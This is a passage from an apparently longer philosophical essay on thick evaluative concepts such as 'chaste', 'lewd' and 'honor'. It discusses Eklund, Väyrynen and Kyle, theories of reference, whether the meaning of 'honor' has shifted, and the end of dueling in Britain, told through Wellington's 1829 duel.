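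Alternatively, "Pamela is chaste" may mean only that she is sexually restrained. A speaker who says it also conveys praise, but the sentence can be true even if the praise is unwarranted. Ordinary words like "yet" work the same way. "Smith hasn't arrived yet" conveys that someone expects Smith, and if nobody does, the sentence is misleading but still true as long as he hasn't arrived. On this analysis, what the villagers said about Pamela was true, even though it conveyed a false view of the value of restraint.

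| Analysis | "Pamela is chaste" | "Pamela is not chaste" | Verdict it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and good | True, if she has some good quality | False, if she has some good quality | Elimination |
| Good because D | False | True | Refutation |
| Gibbard's warranted feeling | False | True | Refutation |
| Warranted feeling, with the importance of limits as a strict precondition | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false | Close to refutation, since no judgment was true |
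| D, with praise only conveyed | True | False | Elimination |

### Why critics don't say that nobody was chaste

Eklund thinks that objectionable concepts can apply to things. He asks the reader to imagine behavior that anyone who uses the word "lewd" would consider a perfect example of lewdness. It is hard to deny that such behavior is lewd, and just as hard to deny that Pamela is chaste.

That could be mere habit, so Eklund also considers longer sentences that contain the word, such as denials. Suppose that "lewd" meant "a sexual display and blameworthy for it". Someone who thinks that no sexual display is blameworthy should then be happy to say "Mick isn't lewd", just as people who don't believe in witches have no trouble saying that their neighbor isn't one. But Eklund expects a critic of "lewd" to find "Mick isn't lewd" as objectionable as "Mick is lewd", because both sentences seem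 to imply that lewdness is worth worrying about. If the problem were in the sentence's truth conditions, the critic could use the word freely and never apply it to anyone.

Someone who rejects the concept of lewdness might say, "Mick isn't lewd, he's sexually provocative." Eklund compares this to saying, "Oliver Hardy isn't fat, he's overweight." Linguists call this metalinguistic negation, because the speaker objects to the choice of words rather than the fact reported.

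Not all thick concepts are like this. Someone who thinks a killing was justified will readily say it wasn't murder, and nobody takes her to be rejecting the concept of murder. Eklund puts "murder" in a different subclass from "lewd" and "rude" because Foot's inference has no special appeal when applied to "murder". The wrongness of a killing may well be part of what makes "That was murder" true, even if the badness of an act is not part of what makes "That was lewd" true. So an answer for one thick concept may not hold for another.

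If Pamela was chaste, a critic of the concept of chastity ought to be able to say so. Yet "Pamela was chaste, but there was nothing good about that" sounds strained from someone who has just said she rejects the concept. Eklund grants that anyone who thinks such concepts apply to things must explain why it sounds strained. He isn't satisfied with the easy explanation that "chaste" conveys an evaluation that isn't part of its meaning, because he thinks this separates thick and thin concepts too sharply. If "good" evaluates by its meaning and "lewd" only by what it conveys, it is unclear where to put "just", which lies somewhere between them.

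Eklund also asks us to imagine people who apply "athletic" to the same bodies as we do but use it as an insult. We would probably say that they mean the same thing by it as we do and have unusual tastes. If they applied "good" to the same things as we do but used it to condemn them, we would say that they meant something else. Eklund thinks that "lewd" resembles both words, because its meaning would change if people either applied it to different acts or stopped using it to condemn. On his account, people who understand "lewd" accept by default that lewd acts are bad, though this may be untrue. The word applies to whatever fits their beliefs about lewdness closely enough.

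This explains how an objectionable concept could apply to something, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular one does. If nothing came close enough, the concept would be empty. In a footnote, Eklund allows that it may be indeterminate whether such concepts are empty, in which case there would be no fact about whether Pamela was chaste.

### Väyrynen on disagreeing with the Pope

Väyrynen agrees with Eklund about denials and examines them in more detail with the word "chaste". He imagines the Pope calling an unmarried couple, Brad and Janet, chaste. Someone who knows the couple might answer that they aren't, because they often have sex, while a stricter Catholic might answer that they aren't, because they abstain but really want to have sex. The first speaker corrects the Pope's facts, and the second corrects his standard. A critic of chastity wants to do neither. She thinks the couple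 would deserve no credit for being chaste, whether or not they are.

If the praise were part of what makes the Pope's sentence true, she could express this disagreement by saying that they aren't chaste. But that would make her sound like the friend or the stricter Catholic. She needs to add something, such as that showing restraint doesn't make anyone good. Väyrynen thinks that "not" is then metalinguistic, as in "He's not rich, he's filthy rich". He concludes that the praise is not part of what makes the sentence true.

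Väyrynen finds further support in the contrast between two remarks. The critic can say that abstinence may well be chaste, although it's in no way good for being chaste. He admits that people may disagree about whether this is acceptable, but it is much more acceptable than saying that abstinence may well be chaste, although it shows no dedication to avoiding sexual provocation. Anyone who says the second has not understood the word. If "chaste" meant "good because restrained", both remarks should sound equally confused.

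He also doubts that saying the concept applies to nothing would explain what is wrong with using it. People who talk about phlogiston are mistaken about what exists, but sorting women into the chaste and the unchaste seems wrong in a different way. It would be strange if the only objection were that no women are chaste.

It is harder to say how "chaste" conveys praise if its meaning doesn't include it. In 2009 Väyrynen considered several mechanisms and found problems with each:

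- Speakers might presuppose that restraint is good, in the way that someone who says "Sam regrets leaving" takes it for granted that Sam left. But a presupposition is normally something that both sides can take for granted, and the Pope knows perfectly well that his critics don't.
- The praise might be a conversational implicature, something a listener works out from the fact that the speaker chose to say this. "Some athletes smoke" suggests in this way that not all of them do, and a speaker can add "but not all do" without repeating herself. It does sound repetitive to say that abstinence is chaste and is also good in a particular way for the restraint it shows.
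- The praise might belong to the meaning of "chaste" on some occasions only. But if it belonged to the meaning when the Pope spoke, a critic who answered "Yes, but there's nothing good about it" would be contradicting herself, and she doesn't seem to be.

By 2013, in his book *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty*, Väyrynen had settled on the view that the evaluation arises from the way people converse, and that it normally stays in the background instead of being the point of the remark. Eklund (2014), in *Thickness and Evaluation*, follows the book in calling this the Pragmatic View. The book's main example is whether a show by the singer Madonna is lewd. A critic of the word "lewd" will avoid saying that it is, but also asking whether it is, saying that it might be, or predicting what the tabloids will do if it is. She wouldn't be asserting that the show is lewd in any of these cases, so the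 assertion can't be what puts her off. Väyrynen also thinks that a speaker can deny the evaluation outright, by saying that whether or not the show is lewd, it isn't bad in any way distinctive of explicit sexual display. By contrast, a person speaking literally can't say that a man is a bachelor but deny that he is unmarried.

### Kyle's defense of evaluative meanings

Kyle (2013), in *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?*, defends the majority position, the Semantic View, on which many thick concepts entail by their meaning that something is good or bad in a way. His main evidence is that "Nancy is generous, and she's not good in any way" sounds nearly as odd as "Jack is a bachelor, and he's not unmarried". Each half of the sentence about Nancy is fine alone, so the oddness must come from combining them. "Nancy is generous, and she's good in a way" is odd too, because the second half seems to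 repeat the first. Kyle argues that neither conversational implicature, presupposition, nor a convention attached to the word can explain both facts. If "generous" entails "good in a way", the first sentence about Nancy is contradictory and the second is redundant, as they seem to be.

An obvious objection is that Ebenezer Scrooge could make perfect sense when he says that Nancy is generous but not good in any way. Kyle replies that the meaning of "a way" varies with the conversation. A clerk at a gas station tells a traveler that there is a way to get from Ithaca to New Haven. A clerk at the bus station says that there isn't any way, meaning that no bus goes there, and both can be right. In Scrooge's conversation, being generous doesn't count as a way of being good.

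Kyle has a different explanation of why critics avoid saying "Pamela is not chaste". When someone says that Smith is not happy, listeners usually take her to mean that he is unhappy, although he might be neither happy nor unhappy. Linguists call this negative strengthening. "Pamela is not chaste" similarly suggests that Pamela is unchaste, and the critic doesn't want to say that either, because she rejects the whole scale on which people are chaste or unchaste. The critic may think the sentence is literally true but avoid it because it is misleading.

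He supports this with a comparison to someone who thinks that nothing is morally right or wrong. She won't say that going to war is right, but she will also hesitate to say that it's not right, because people would conclude that she thinks it's wrong. Nobody infers from her hesitation that "right" has no evaluative meaning. This is a good reply to both Väyrynen's and Eklund's versions of the argument from denials. It also predicts that the critic will be comfortable saying that Pamela is neither chaste nor unchaste, because this cancels the suggestion that Pamela is unchaste. Väyrynen says that a sentence like this sounds fine to many people, but he notes that we would expect the same if "chaste" presupposed that restraint is good.

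Questions and conditionals don't have to contain a "not", so Kyle needs a different explanation for the critic's reluctance to use them. He says that "If abstinence is chaste, so is not wanting sex" suggests that abstinence might be chaste, which the critic doesn't believe. He also thinks her reluctance is weaker here, and she might happily say such a thing to tease a pious friend. Some reluctance may have little to do with rejecting values. Kyle notes that many people who believe premarital sex is wrong would still rather not say "fornicate".

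Kyle's *Review of The Lewd, the Rude, and the Nasty* also answers the arguments of Väyrynen's book. "Anna didn't stop smoking" conveys that Anna used to smoke, just as "Anna stopped smoking" does, but this doesn't show that "stop" means nothing beyond what it conveys about her past. "Lewd" could likewise have one evaluation in its meaning and another that survives when someone denies or asks whether a thing is lewd. Väyrynen would object that we don't need two evaluations, since we shouldn't put into a word's meaning what general principles of conversation can explain. Kyle responds that Väyrynen also has to put something into the meaning of "lewd", namely that the display transgresses conventional boundaries. A defender of the Semantic View can instead say that the display is bad in a certain way, which puts no more into the word's meaning than Väyrynen does. This shows that the Semantic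 View could be true of "lewd", but it gives no independent reason to think that the word carries two evaluations.

Kyle's positive evidence is also weaker for chastity than for generosity. He tests "generous", "kind", "courageous", "murder" and "brutal" and says that "chaste" and "lewd" are likely to behave similarly, but almost everyone shares the values behind the words he tests. "Pamela is chaste, and there's nothing good about that" may strike many people today as unkind to Pamela, but it doesn't sound much like a contradiction.

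Even if Kyle is right about "chaste", it doesn't follow that the villagers were wrong about Pamela. He says that people who despise thieves can truthfully say a woman isn't good in any way, even if she is a good thief, because being a good thief doesn't count in their conversation. It could count in other conversations. If being good by the village's standards is also a way of being good, then Pamela was good in that way and the villagers spoke truly. The critic could admit this and still say, in her own conversation, that Pamela's restraint didn't make her good in any way. Kyle doesn't apply his view to chastity in this way, and the critic might reply that a good thief is at least good at something. But the Semantic View supports refutation only if the goodness it builds into "chaste" is a kind that Pamela really lacked.

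### Why parish records can't settle the matter

Two historians could agree about everything that happened in Pamela's village, including who had lovers, what the neighbors said about them, and when and why people stopped saying it. They could also agree that sexual restraint is not admirable in itself, and still disagree about whether the villagers were ever right to call someone chaste. One thinks that "chaste" meant "good because restrained", so she concludes that the villagers never made a true judgment that anyone was chaste. The other thinks that the word meant "restrained" and conveyed praise, so he concludes that they made hundreds. More letters or court cases about Pamela's conduct would not settle this, because the historians disagree about what the word meant.

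Historical evidence can still bear on the meaning of "chaste". Suppose we found letters from a rake who thought restraint was foolish and complained that Pamela was chaste. He would seem to be describing her conduct without praising it. Eklund discusses a similar example from the English philosopher Simon Blackburn, in which someone complains that last year's carnival wasn't lewd enough. But Eklund points out that people can use even thin concepts without their usual evaluation, as Satan does in *Paradise Lost* when he says "Evil, be thou my good". A few such letters would not show that "chaste" was free of praise, though a great many might suggest it.

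The philosophers' evidence has a similar limit, because it consists mostly of sentences that sound right or wrong to them, and they sometimes disagree. Väyrynen finds it acceptable to say that, whether or not a show is lewd, it isn't bad in any way distinctive of sexual display. Kyle and another reviewer, Matthew Bedke, do not. Experimenters have since tested thick terms on larger groups of speakers. But any living speaker learned "chaste" after most people had stopped using it to guide their lives, and praise that was once part of the word's meaning may now be only conveyed by its use, or the reverse.

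It may also be indeterminate whether the evaluation belongs to the meaning of a thick term or only to its use. Väyrynen mentions this view but says he finds it hard to assess. If it is true of "chaste", the villagers' usage never settled the question the two historians are arguing about, and neither refutation nor elimination would be strictly correct.

In a later essay, Eklund also objects that Väyrynen's arguments are about words, whereas people may think with concepts that no single word expresses. Suppose that "chaste" only ever meant "restrained". The villagers could still have thought that Pamela was good because of her restraint, and used the word to convey that thought. If the critic is right, the thought was false even though what they said was true. So a historian of the concept has to decide whether she is asking about what people said or what they thought when they said it.

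Some judgments could be false for reasons unrelated to praise. Väyrynen distinguishes concepts that people reject for their values from those they reject for other reasons. "Sinful", for example, may imply something about God, and "sexually perverted" may imply that some sexual acts are unnatural in a sense that applies to nothing. If a bishop who called Pamela "chaste" meant that she was obeying a divine command, and there was no such command, what he said was false on every analysis in the table.

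## Whether "honor" still means what it meant

People rarely call anyone chaste now, but they still talk about honor. They promise things on their honor, and conference speakers say it is an honor to be there. Yet the word may now refer to something other than what a gentleman in 1780 could lose by refusing a duel. If so, he could have been right that he would lose his honor by refusing, and someone who denies it today could also be right, because they mean different things by the word. To find out whether "honor" has undergone such a reference shift, we have to ask what the gentleman was talking about and what makes a word refer to one thing rather than another.

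### The older senses and what survives of them

"Honor" already had several meanings when gentlemen still fought duels. The senses listed in Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 include nobility of soul, reputation, the privileges of rank and, in women, chastity.

One of these uses was to describe a person's standing under a code. Tocqueville thought such codes served the needs of the groups that kept them. Feudal nobles lived by war, so they put courage above every other virtue. Their code let a noble enrich himself by gambling or fighting but not by working. They also had a special name, "felony", for a vassal's treachery to his lord.

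Honor could also mean integrity. Pitt-Rivers writes in *The code of Honour* that moral philosophers commonly treat honor as a state of conscience, the absence of self-reproach. A man is then the only judge of his own honor, because nobody else can see his motives. This kind of honor can't be damaged by slander or repaired by shooting the slanderer.

A woman's honor was mostly her sexual reputation. In Sicily, people called the men's part of a family's honor the "name" and the women's part the "blood", which depended on how pure the women were, or how pure people imagined them to be. The family shared a single honor, so a daughter who took a lover could damage her brothers' honor too.

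Of these senses of "honor", integrity is the easiest to find today, though people are more likely to call it "integrity" than "honor". The sexual sense survives in families that would punish a daughter for losing her honor. Elsewhere, someone who says that a woman has lost her honor is probably joking or describing the plot of an older work, such as an opera.

The code sense of "honor" has survived where people seldom use the word. Demetriou points out that plagiarism is shameful for an academic and obscurity is not, because a plagiarist has broken the code that defines membership in the group. He also distinguishes contempt for someone dishonorable from anger at someone unjust. A plagiarist's colleagues may feel both, but their contempt doesn't depend on whether the person he copied from was harmed, or is even alive.

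Patty (2017) argues that honor is not an outdated concept, and mentions honorary degrees, books written in honor of a mentor, honor killings and the codes of the Mafia. Patty is right that the word is still in use, but only some of these uses have much to do with what the gentleman of 1780 was afraid of losing. An honorary degree is what the philosopher William Lad Sessions calls conferred honor, which comes from being the best at something. It is one of five kinds of honor he distinguishes, according to Herrman (2019) in *William Sessions on Honor*. Almost nobody has an honorary degree, and lacking one is no disgrace. A journalist who writes about an honor killing is usually describing the killers' concept without sharing it. The mafioso, however, does judge people by a code.

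### Two theories of reference

On a descriptive theory of reference, a word refers to whatever fits its users' beliefs. On a causal theory, it refers to whatever causes those beliefs in the right way, even if many of them are wrong. People who thought water was an element were still talking about water. A causal theorist says this is because water was what they drank and washed in when they learned the word. A descriptive theorist has to say that water fitted their other beliefs well enough.

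Eklund uses the word "conception" for the widely held and firmly entrenched beliefs that people associate with a concept. In 1780, a gentleman's conception of honor might have included the beliefs that a man of honor keeps his word, answers a challenge, belongs to a certain rank and would rather die than be disgraced. Descriptive theorists such as David Lewis and Frank Jackson think a word refers to whatever comes closest to satisfying such a conception, provided it comes close enough. In 1780, that was probably standing among gentlemen. If we now drop the beliefs about challenges and rank, integrity comes closer, so the word now refers to something else.

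A causal theorist asks what sustained the gentleman's beliefs. It was probably the way gentlemen treated one another, including whom they invited to dinner and whom they refused to greet in the street. What people now say about a man of honor seems to depend more on whether he keeps promises he could easily break, which also suggests a shift in meaning. The causal theorist might reply that each generation learned the word from the one before and meant to use it in the same way, but English speakers did the same with "deer" while its meaning was narrowing.

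Both kinds of theory have known faults. Hao explains in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that descriptive theories have trouble showing how scientists keep talking about the same thing when their theories change, while critics say that causal theories make reference too easy. Something will always cause people to talk about honor, so under a careless causal theory the word could never fail to refer. Brigandt (2005) argues in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change* that the causal theory is incomplete even for a biological term, "homology", and that adding descriptions doesn't fix it. He thinks we must also consider what scientists use the concept for. Gentlemen used the concept of honor partly to decide whom to admit to their company and whom they had to fight. Today people use it mainly to decide whom to trust or admire, which is another reason to think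 that what the word refers to has changed.

### Which beliefs were part of the meaning

On what Eklund calls the conception view, a concept is thick if people's entrenched beliefs connect it to both a description and an evaluation. This would explain why it seemed obvious to a gentleman that anyone who ducked a challenge was dishonored, and that dishonor was bad. Both beliefs were entrenched, but one or both could be false while "honor" still referred to something.

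Eklund thinks the view is on the right track but too broad. People also have entrenched beliefs about which kinds of things are good, such as that relieving pain is good, so the view makes even *good* a thick concept. He adds that the view ought to explain why people would mistake an entrenched belief for one that is true by definition, since the two are so different. He therefore relies instead on what competent speakers accept by default, a connection that is stronger than entrenchment but still doesn't guarantee truth.

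If the belief that a gentleman must answer a challenge was like the old belief that whales are fish, people could give it up and still mean the same thing by "honor." But if accepting it by default was part of understanding the word, people today who don't accept it even by default mean something else by it.

Eklund's discussion of logic suggests that a Quaker in 1780 who thought dueling was murder could still understand "honor" exactly as the gentleman did. Some logicians reject even very basic laws of logic, and we don't conclude that they have misunderstood the word "if", because they have special reasons for what they say. The Quaker also had special reasons for rejecting what followed from "honor". A teenager today has no special reason to deny that a man must answer a challenge, and has simply never supposed that he must.

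Eklund's comparison of "lewd" with "good" and "athletic" leads to the same result. He concluded from it that a thick word changes its meaning if either the description or the evaluation changes. People today still use "honor" to praise, but they don't apply it to all the conduct that the gentleman did. By this standard, "honor" has changed its meaning, unless the description was more general than it looks.

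Tocqueville thought "honor" had a more general meaning than aristocrats gave it. When they spoke of honor, they "gave a generic name to what was only a species". The American businessmen he met had honor too, but under different rules. A bold speculator who went bankrupt kept his honor, and a rich young man with no wish to work had to take up a profession to avoid contempt. In Europe, Tocqueville had seen men stay idle, and bored, to keep the esteem of their equals. On this reading, "honor" always meant a person's standing under the code of their own group. Its meaning stayed the same when the codes changed, just as the meaning of "legal" stays the same when the French legislature passes a new law.

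But Tocqueville also thought that as classes disappear, the rules of honor become fewer, vaguer, and closer to the morality that everyone accepts. If that went far enough, a man would lose his standing only for conduct that also showed a lack of integrity. Then we could no longer tell from how people used the word "honor" whether they meant standing or integrity.

### Partial reference

Philosophers of science have met a similar problem with the word "mass". In a passage that *Meaning spaces* quotes, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn said that Newton and Einstein used the word for different things, since Newtonian mass is conserved and Einsteinian mass can be converted into energy. The American philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that relativity has two quantities Newton might have been referring to. A body's rest mass is the same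 for all observers, whereas its relativistic mass increases with its speed relative to the observer. Newton believed that a body's mass is the same for all observers, which is true only of rest mass. But he also believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is strictly true only of relativistic mass.

Nothing Newton said or did settles whether he was using "mass" to refer to rest mass or relativistic mass. Field's solution, summarized in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further issues*, is that the word partially referred to both. A sentence containing "mass" is determinately true if it is true on both readings, determinately false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. So Newton was right that a body with more mass takes more force to accelerate, because this is true of either quantity.

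We can treat "honor" in the same way, with standing under the gentleman's code and integrity as the two candidates. The sentence "A gentleman who cheats at cards loses his honor" is true if "honor" means integrity. It is also true if "honor" means standing, even if nobody catches him, because the code gives him, in Appiah's terms, a right to respect, and a cheat loses that right even while others still respect him. So the sentence is determinately true.

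The sentence "A gentleman who declines a challenge loses his honor" is true if "honor" means his standing but false if it means his integrity, since he may decline because he thinks it wrong to kill a man over a remark. If "honor" partially referred to both, the sentence was neither true nor false.

A gentleman could also keep his standing while losing his integrity. The clergyman William Paley complained in 1785 that the law of honor did not condemn a gentleman for harming tradesmen by paying them late. The sentence "A gentleman who never pays his tailor loses his honor" was therefore false if "honor" meant his standing, though it may well have been true if it meant his integrity.

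Field calls it denotational refinement when people later settle on one of the candidates. "Honor" has been refined in this way if it once partially referred to both standing and integrity but now refers only to integrity. This is a smaller change than a complete reference shift. The gentleman's remark about cheating is still true, while his remark about challenges, which had no truth value, is now false.

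The comparison with "mass" is imperfect, because nobody before relativity could have distinguished the two quantities, while many gentlemen could distinguish their standing from their conscience. Tocqueville relied on that distinction in his remark about refusing a duel. Appiah reports that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick mostly discussed honor in order to contrast the upper-class code with morality. When someone who made this distinction said that a man lost his honor by declining a challenge, he meant standing, and what he said was true. Partial reference suits people who had never separated standing from conscience, such as a father who taught his sons that a man of honor tells the truth and fights when he must.

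Earlier speakers' use of "honor" may usually have had a definite reference. *Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau, 1996) argues that the definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, but that this usually doesn't matter because it doesn't normally leave open what the terms refer to. A father who had met only honest men who fought and liars who ran away would never have needed to say whether he meant honesty or willingness to fight. His word would still have had two possible referents, because a man could have one quality without the other, even if the father had never met such a man. The imprecision would have made no practical difference to him until a son announced that his conscience forbade him to duel.

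A woman's honor doesn't fit this pattern. People who heard that a lady had lost her honor took it to be about her chastity, not about cheating at cards. Either "honor" had a separate sense for women, or it meant a person's standing in both cases and the code had different rules for men and women.

### Whether dignity replaced honor

Peter Berger thought that dignity had taken honor's place. In *On the Obsolescence of the Concept of Honor* (1970), he argued that honor belongs to a world in which people find their identity in their social roles. A knight was most fully himself when he rode out in armor under his coat of arms. Modern people think of their real selves as separate from their roles, and so they have come to care about dignity. Berger described honor as "a direct expression of status" (quoted in *Teaching Honor and Dignity*) that separates equals from inferiors, whereas dignity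 "always relates to the intrinsic humanity divested of all socially imposed roles or norms".

He supported this by observing that most of his contemporaries could no longer understand insults. Insulting a man's rank attacks the man himself if his rank is his identity, but if he sees it as external to him, he may be annoyed but loses nothing.

If Berger is right, the word "honor" hasn't shifted in reference. If it had, people would now use it for the worth every human being has, but they use "dignity" for that. A prison reformer might say that inmates keep their dignity whatever they have done, but she would puzzle people if she said that they keep their honor. The word "dignity" has shifted. A bishop's dignity used to be his office, and we still call people of high rank dignitaries.

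Berger is therefore describing a replacement, but dignity can replace only part of honor. Unlike dignity in Berger's sense, honor can be lost, and one person can have more of it than another. Tabletalk objects that honor requires certain virtues and dignity requires none. This is true, since a torturer has as much dignity as his victim, but it is a fault only if we expect to use dignity to decide whom to admire. Dignity limits what we may do to people, including people we despise, and we judge whether to trust them by their integrity.

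Nobody can lose dignity by breaking a code, so it has no counterpart to dishonor. It is hard to see what would be left of the gentleman's concept of honor without the possibility of disgrace. This is a problem for the view that honor is a right to respect, and that dignity is the same right under a new code that gives it to everyone for being human. On that view, only the rules have changed, as in Tocqueville's reading.

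Berger's history is also open to dispute. *Teaching Honor and Dignity* treats both as important values in every society and argues that simply opposing them hinders our understanding of conflict. If people in honor societies already had a concept of dignity, it didn't arise to fill a gap. Berger also needs evidence, independent of honor's decline, that people came to think of themselves differently. Otherwise he is using the decline to show that identities changed, and then using that change to explain the decline. Honor does seem to last among people who identify strongly with a role, such as army officers and scholars, which counts in his favor.

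### Words that outlive their concepts

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre opened *After Virtue* (1981) with a story about people who try to revive science after a catastrophe has destroyed most of it. As Malik (2012) retells it in *A Book in Progress, Part 18*, they memorize surviving fragments of the periodic table and argue about relativity and phlogiston, without realizing that they don't understand the beliefs behind the words. MacIntyre thought that modern moral language is in the same condition, because we have kept words such as "good" and "ought" but lost the way of life and the beliefs about human purposes that once gave them their sense.

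Conant (2025), in *Nietzsche, Kierkegaard and Anscombe on Moral Unintelligibility*, examines a similar charge, that some moral concepts still appear after they have stopped being intelligible, though his ultimate aim is neither to defend nor to attack it. The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made this charge in 1958 about the moral "ought". She thought the word had made sense as part of a belief in divine law, and that people had kept the word after dropping the belief. It was as if they still called one another criminals long after abolishing the criminal law and forgetting the courts had existed.

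"On my honor" looks like such a fragment. In medieval England a lord's honor could be the group of manors he held, and when he swore on it he may have been offering his land as security. A Boy Scout who uses the phrase isn't pledging land, but he understands it well enough, because he knows he is making a solemn promise.

MacIntyre's story fits honor badly in another way. His scientists don't know they have lost anything, whereas people who find honor obsolete know that their ancestors took it more seriously. The story fits better where people still use the word to argue. Suppose a senator says that the nation's honor requires a war. We can ask him which group of nations would stop respecting his country if it didn't fight, and what rule it would have broken. If he can't answer but still thinks he has given a reason, he is in roughly the position of MacIntyre's scientists. Tocqueville anticipated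 this when he wrote that in a democracy the law of honor exists but "has no organs to promulgate it".

The American philosopher Cora Diamond gave a fuller account of what people lose in *Losing Your Concepts* (1988). She thought philosophers had too narrow an idea of what concepts are for. "Human being" and "Homo sapiens" apply to the same creatures but are different concepts. To have the concept "human being" is to take part in a life shaped by it, in which people, for instance, give one another names and bury their dead. Saying that "human being" adds a favorable evaluation doesn't explain this difference.

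If Diamond is right, theories of reference leave out much of what happened to honor. A devoted reader of Regency novels may be able to say which characters behaved honorably, and she may cheer for them. She sorts people as the gentleman did and shares his approval, but she has never waited for a friend to return with the terms of a duel or wondered whether a man's tone obliged her to challenge him. Her word could refer to exactly what the gentleman's did, and the concept would still be lost in Diamond's sense. But Diamond's standard is demanding. The life around a concept is always changing, and she gives no obvious way to say how much of it must disappear before the concept is lost. A gentleman who would never have fought a duel but still dreaded being called a coward, for example, had some of that life.

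The English philosopher Roger Teichmann asked in *Conceptual Corruption* (2021) whether we can lose concepts at all. Anyone who understands the sentence "There is no phlogiston" must have some grasp of what phlogiston was supposed to be, so even this apparently clear case of a lost concept is doubtful. In the same way, a person who says that nobody loses his honor by declining a challenge seems to have kept the concept she is rejecting. Teichmann answers that a concept involves more than determining which things a word applies to, so the loss Diamond describes can happen. A person can understand the gentleman's rule well enough to reject it and still have lost the concept of honor as a part of her life.

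Teichmann also considers whether having some concepts might be a misfortune, if losing others is. He thinks that using words confusedly makes their meaning confused, and that we can recognize this when people are muddled and fall back on empty phrases when using a certain vocabulary, but reason well enough about other things.

Gentlemen could become confused in this way about honor. Suppose a man accused of cheating at cards fights his accuser, and his friends say afterward that he has cleared his honor. If they mean that other gentlemen must now receive him, they may be right. If they mean that he didn't cheat, the duel is no evidence of that, and they would never have accepted a duel as proof of who owned a horse. We would have to read their letters to find out how many of them made this mistake and how many knew that their friend had cheated but still received him.

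## How dueling ended in Britain

In March 1829 the British prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, fought a duel with an earl who had insulted him in a newspaper. The last fatal duel between Englishmen in England was in 1845. Another fatal duel in 1852 was between two French exiles, although The New York Review of Books describes them as English gentlemen. Appiah argues that British gentlemen stopped dueling because they cared about honor. If they instead stopped because they no longer cared about it, the end of dueling was also the loss of a concept.

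### Appiah's theory of moral revolutions

In *An Awkward Encounter*, an extract from his book *The Honor Code*, Appiah (2010) calls the end of dueling the first of the "moral revolutions" he wants to explain, which also include the end of footbinding in China. In each case, he finds that people knew the arguments against the practice long before they gave it up. Goldblatt (2010), in his review *The Honour Code*, notes that the church had long called dueling immoral, Enlightenment philosophers had called it irrational, and states across Europe had outlawed it. Gentlemen often accepted these arguments and dueled anyway. Appiah concludes that moral argument is rarely enough to end such practices, and that they end when the honor code changes and people become ashamed of them.

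Appiah calls the people who accept the same code an honor world. Demetriou (2013), in his review *The Honor Code*, explains that Appiah distinguishes two kinds of honor within it. Everyone in good standing has equal peer honor. Competitive honor comes in degrees, because it is a right to esteem for some excellence. Wellington had beaten Napoleon at Waterloo, so he had far more competitive honor than the Earl of Winchilsea, but the two men had the same peer honor. That is why Wellington had to answer an insult from a fairly obscure earl but not one from a journalist. Dolphin (1996), in *Gentlemanly Satisfaction*, notes that soon after the duel Wellington took a newspaper editor to court for libel, at a time when few people thought political journalists were fit to duel with a nobleman.

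Appiah also separates honor from morality. He thinks morality concerns what we owe other people, whereas honor matters because respect is part of a good life. An honor code can therefore require something immoral.

### The duel at Battersea Fields

Wellington's government feared a rebellion in Ireland and had decided to let Catholics sit in Parliament. Winchilsea was among the Tories who saw this as a betrayal of the Protestant constitution. On March 16, 1829, the Standard newspaper printed a letter in which he withdrew his subscription to King's College, London, an Anglican college that Wellington had helped found the year before. Winchilsea wrote that Wellington's support for the college had been a "blind" to hide his plans to bring Catholicism into the state. According to Dolphin, a politician could safely attack an opponent's opinions and even his intelligence in print, but Winchilsea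 had attacked Wellington's character.

Wellington wrote the same day to ask whether the letter was genuine. When Winchilsea confirmed it, Wellington demanded reparation. Winchilsea offered to say he had been mistaken if Wellington would state that he had not been planning Catholic emancipation when he presided at the college's inauguration. Wellington could probably have said so truthfully, since Dolphin finds no sign that he changed his mind until about five weeks later. But he refused because he did not accept that anyone had a right to make him justify himself.

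The seconds, the friends who represented each man, took over the negotiations. Wellington's was Sir Henry Hardinge, the secretary at war, and Winchilsea's was the Earl of Falmouth. By Friday afternoon, March 20, they had agreed on a time and place. Wellington wrote the formal challenge only after that, asking for the satisfaction "which a Gentleman never refuses to give".

They met in Battersea Fields, south of the Thames, at about eight the next morning. Wellington's doctor, John Hume, loaded the duke's pistols because Hardinge had lost a hand in the Napoleonic Wars. Falmouth was shaking so badly that Hume offered to load for him too. Falmouth wanted the men to stand eighteen paces apart, but Hardinge insisted on twelve. Appiah also recounts that Wellington complained that Winchilsea was standing too near a ditch and would fall into it if hit.

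When Hardinge gave the word to fire, Winchilsea kept his arm at his side. Wellington hesitated, then fired and missed. Winchilsea raised his pistol and fired into the air. People disagreed afterward about whether Wellington had meant to hit Winchilsea. Wellington told a biographer that he had fired wide, but a cabinet colleague recorded that he had aimed at the legs, and Winchilsea said the bullet had passed unpleasantly close to his hair.

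Falmouth then produced a written statement of regret. Wellington said it was not an apology, and Hardinge threatened to resume the duel unless the statement contained the word "apology". Hume persuaded Falmouth to add "in apology" in pencil. Wellington touched his hat, wished the two earls good morning and rode away.

Winchilsea had planned most of this the night before. Before the duel, Falmouth handed Hardinge a sealed letter in which Winchilsea admitted that he had been wrong to publish his accusation. Winchilsea wrote that he would not fire at Wellington and would express regret after the first shot. If he had apologized any sooner, he explained, people might have said things about him that would have made his life "utterly worthless". Falmouth gave Hume the same explanation as they walked back to the carriages. The Courier, a pro-government newspaper, observed that nobody could now attribute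 Winchilsea's apology to fear.

Wellington's motives were mixed. The New York Review of Books quotes Appiah's view that he "was defending his honor as a gentleman", but a month after the duel Wellington told the Duke of Buckingham that he had immediately seen the "advantage" that Winchilsea's letter gave him. The courts were closed until May, too late to affect the Catholic bill, which would pass or fail by mid-April. On the day of the duel, his staff copied seventeen documents about the quarrel and sent them to the Courier to publish. He was using the duel to win a political argument, but this could work only if other peers took his honor seriously.

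Dolphin reports that, outside Winchilsea's faction, about as many people praised Wellington for issuing the challenge as blamed him for risking his life. King George IV approved of his conduct. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham called him an "ILL-ADVISED MAN" and asked him to imagine the confusion if he had died, or if the House of Lords had been trying him for murder when it should have been passing his bill. John Cam Hobhouse, a radical member of Parliament, thought Winchilsea had got off too lightly and should have stood a second shot. Cartoonists made fun of the affair. Some critics said Wellington should have treated the insult with contempt, which is advice about how to keep one's honor.

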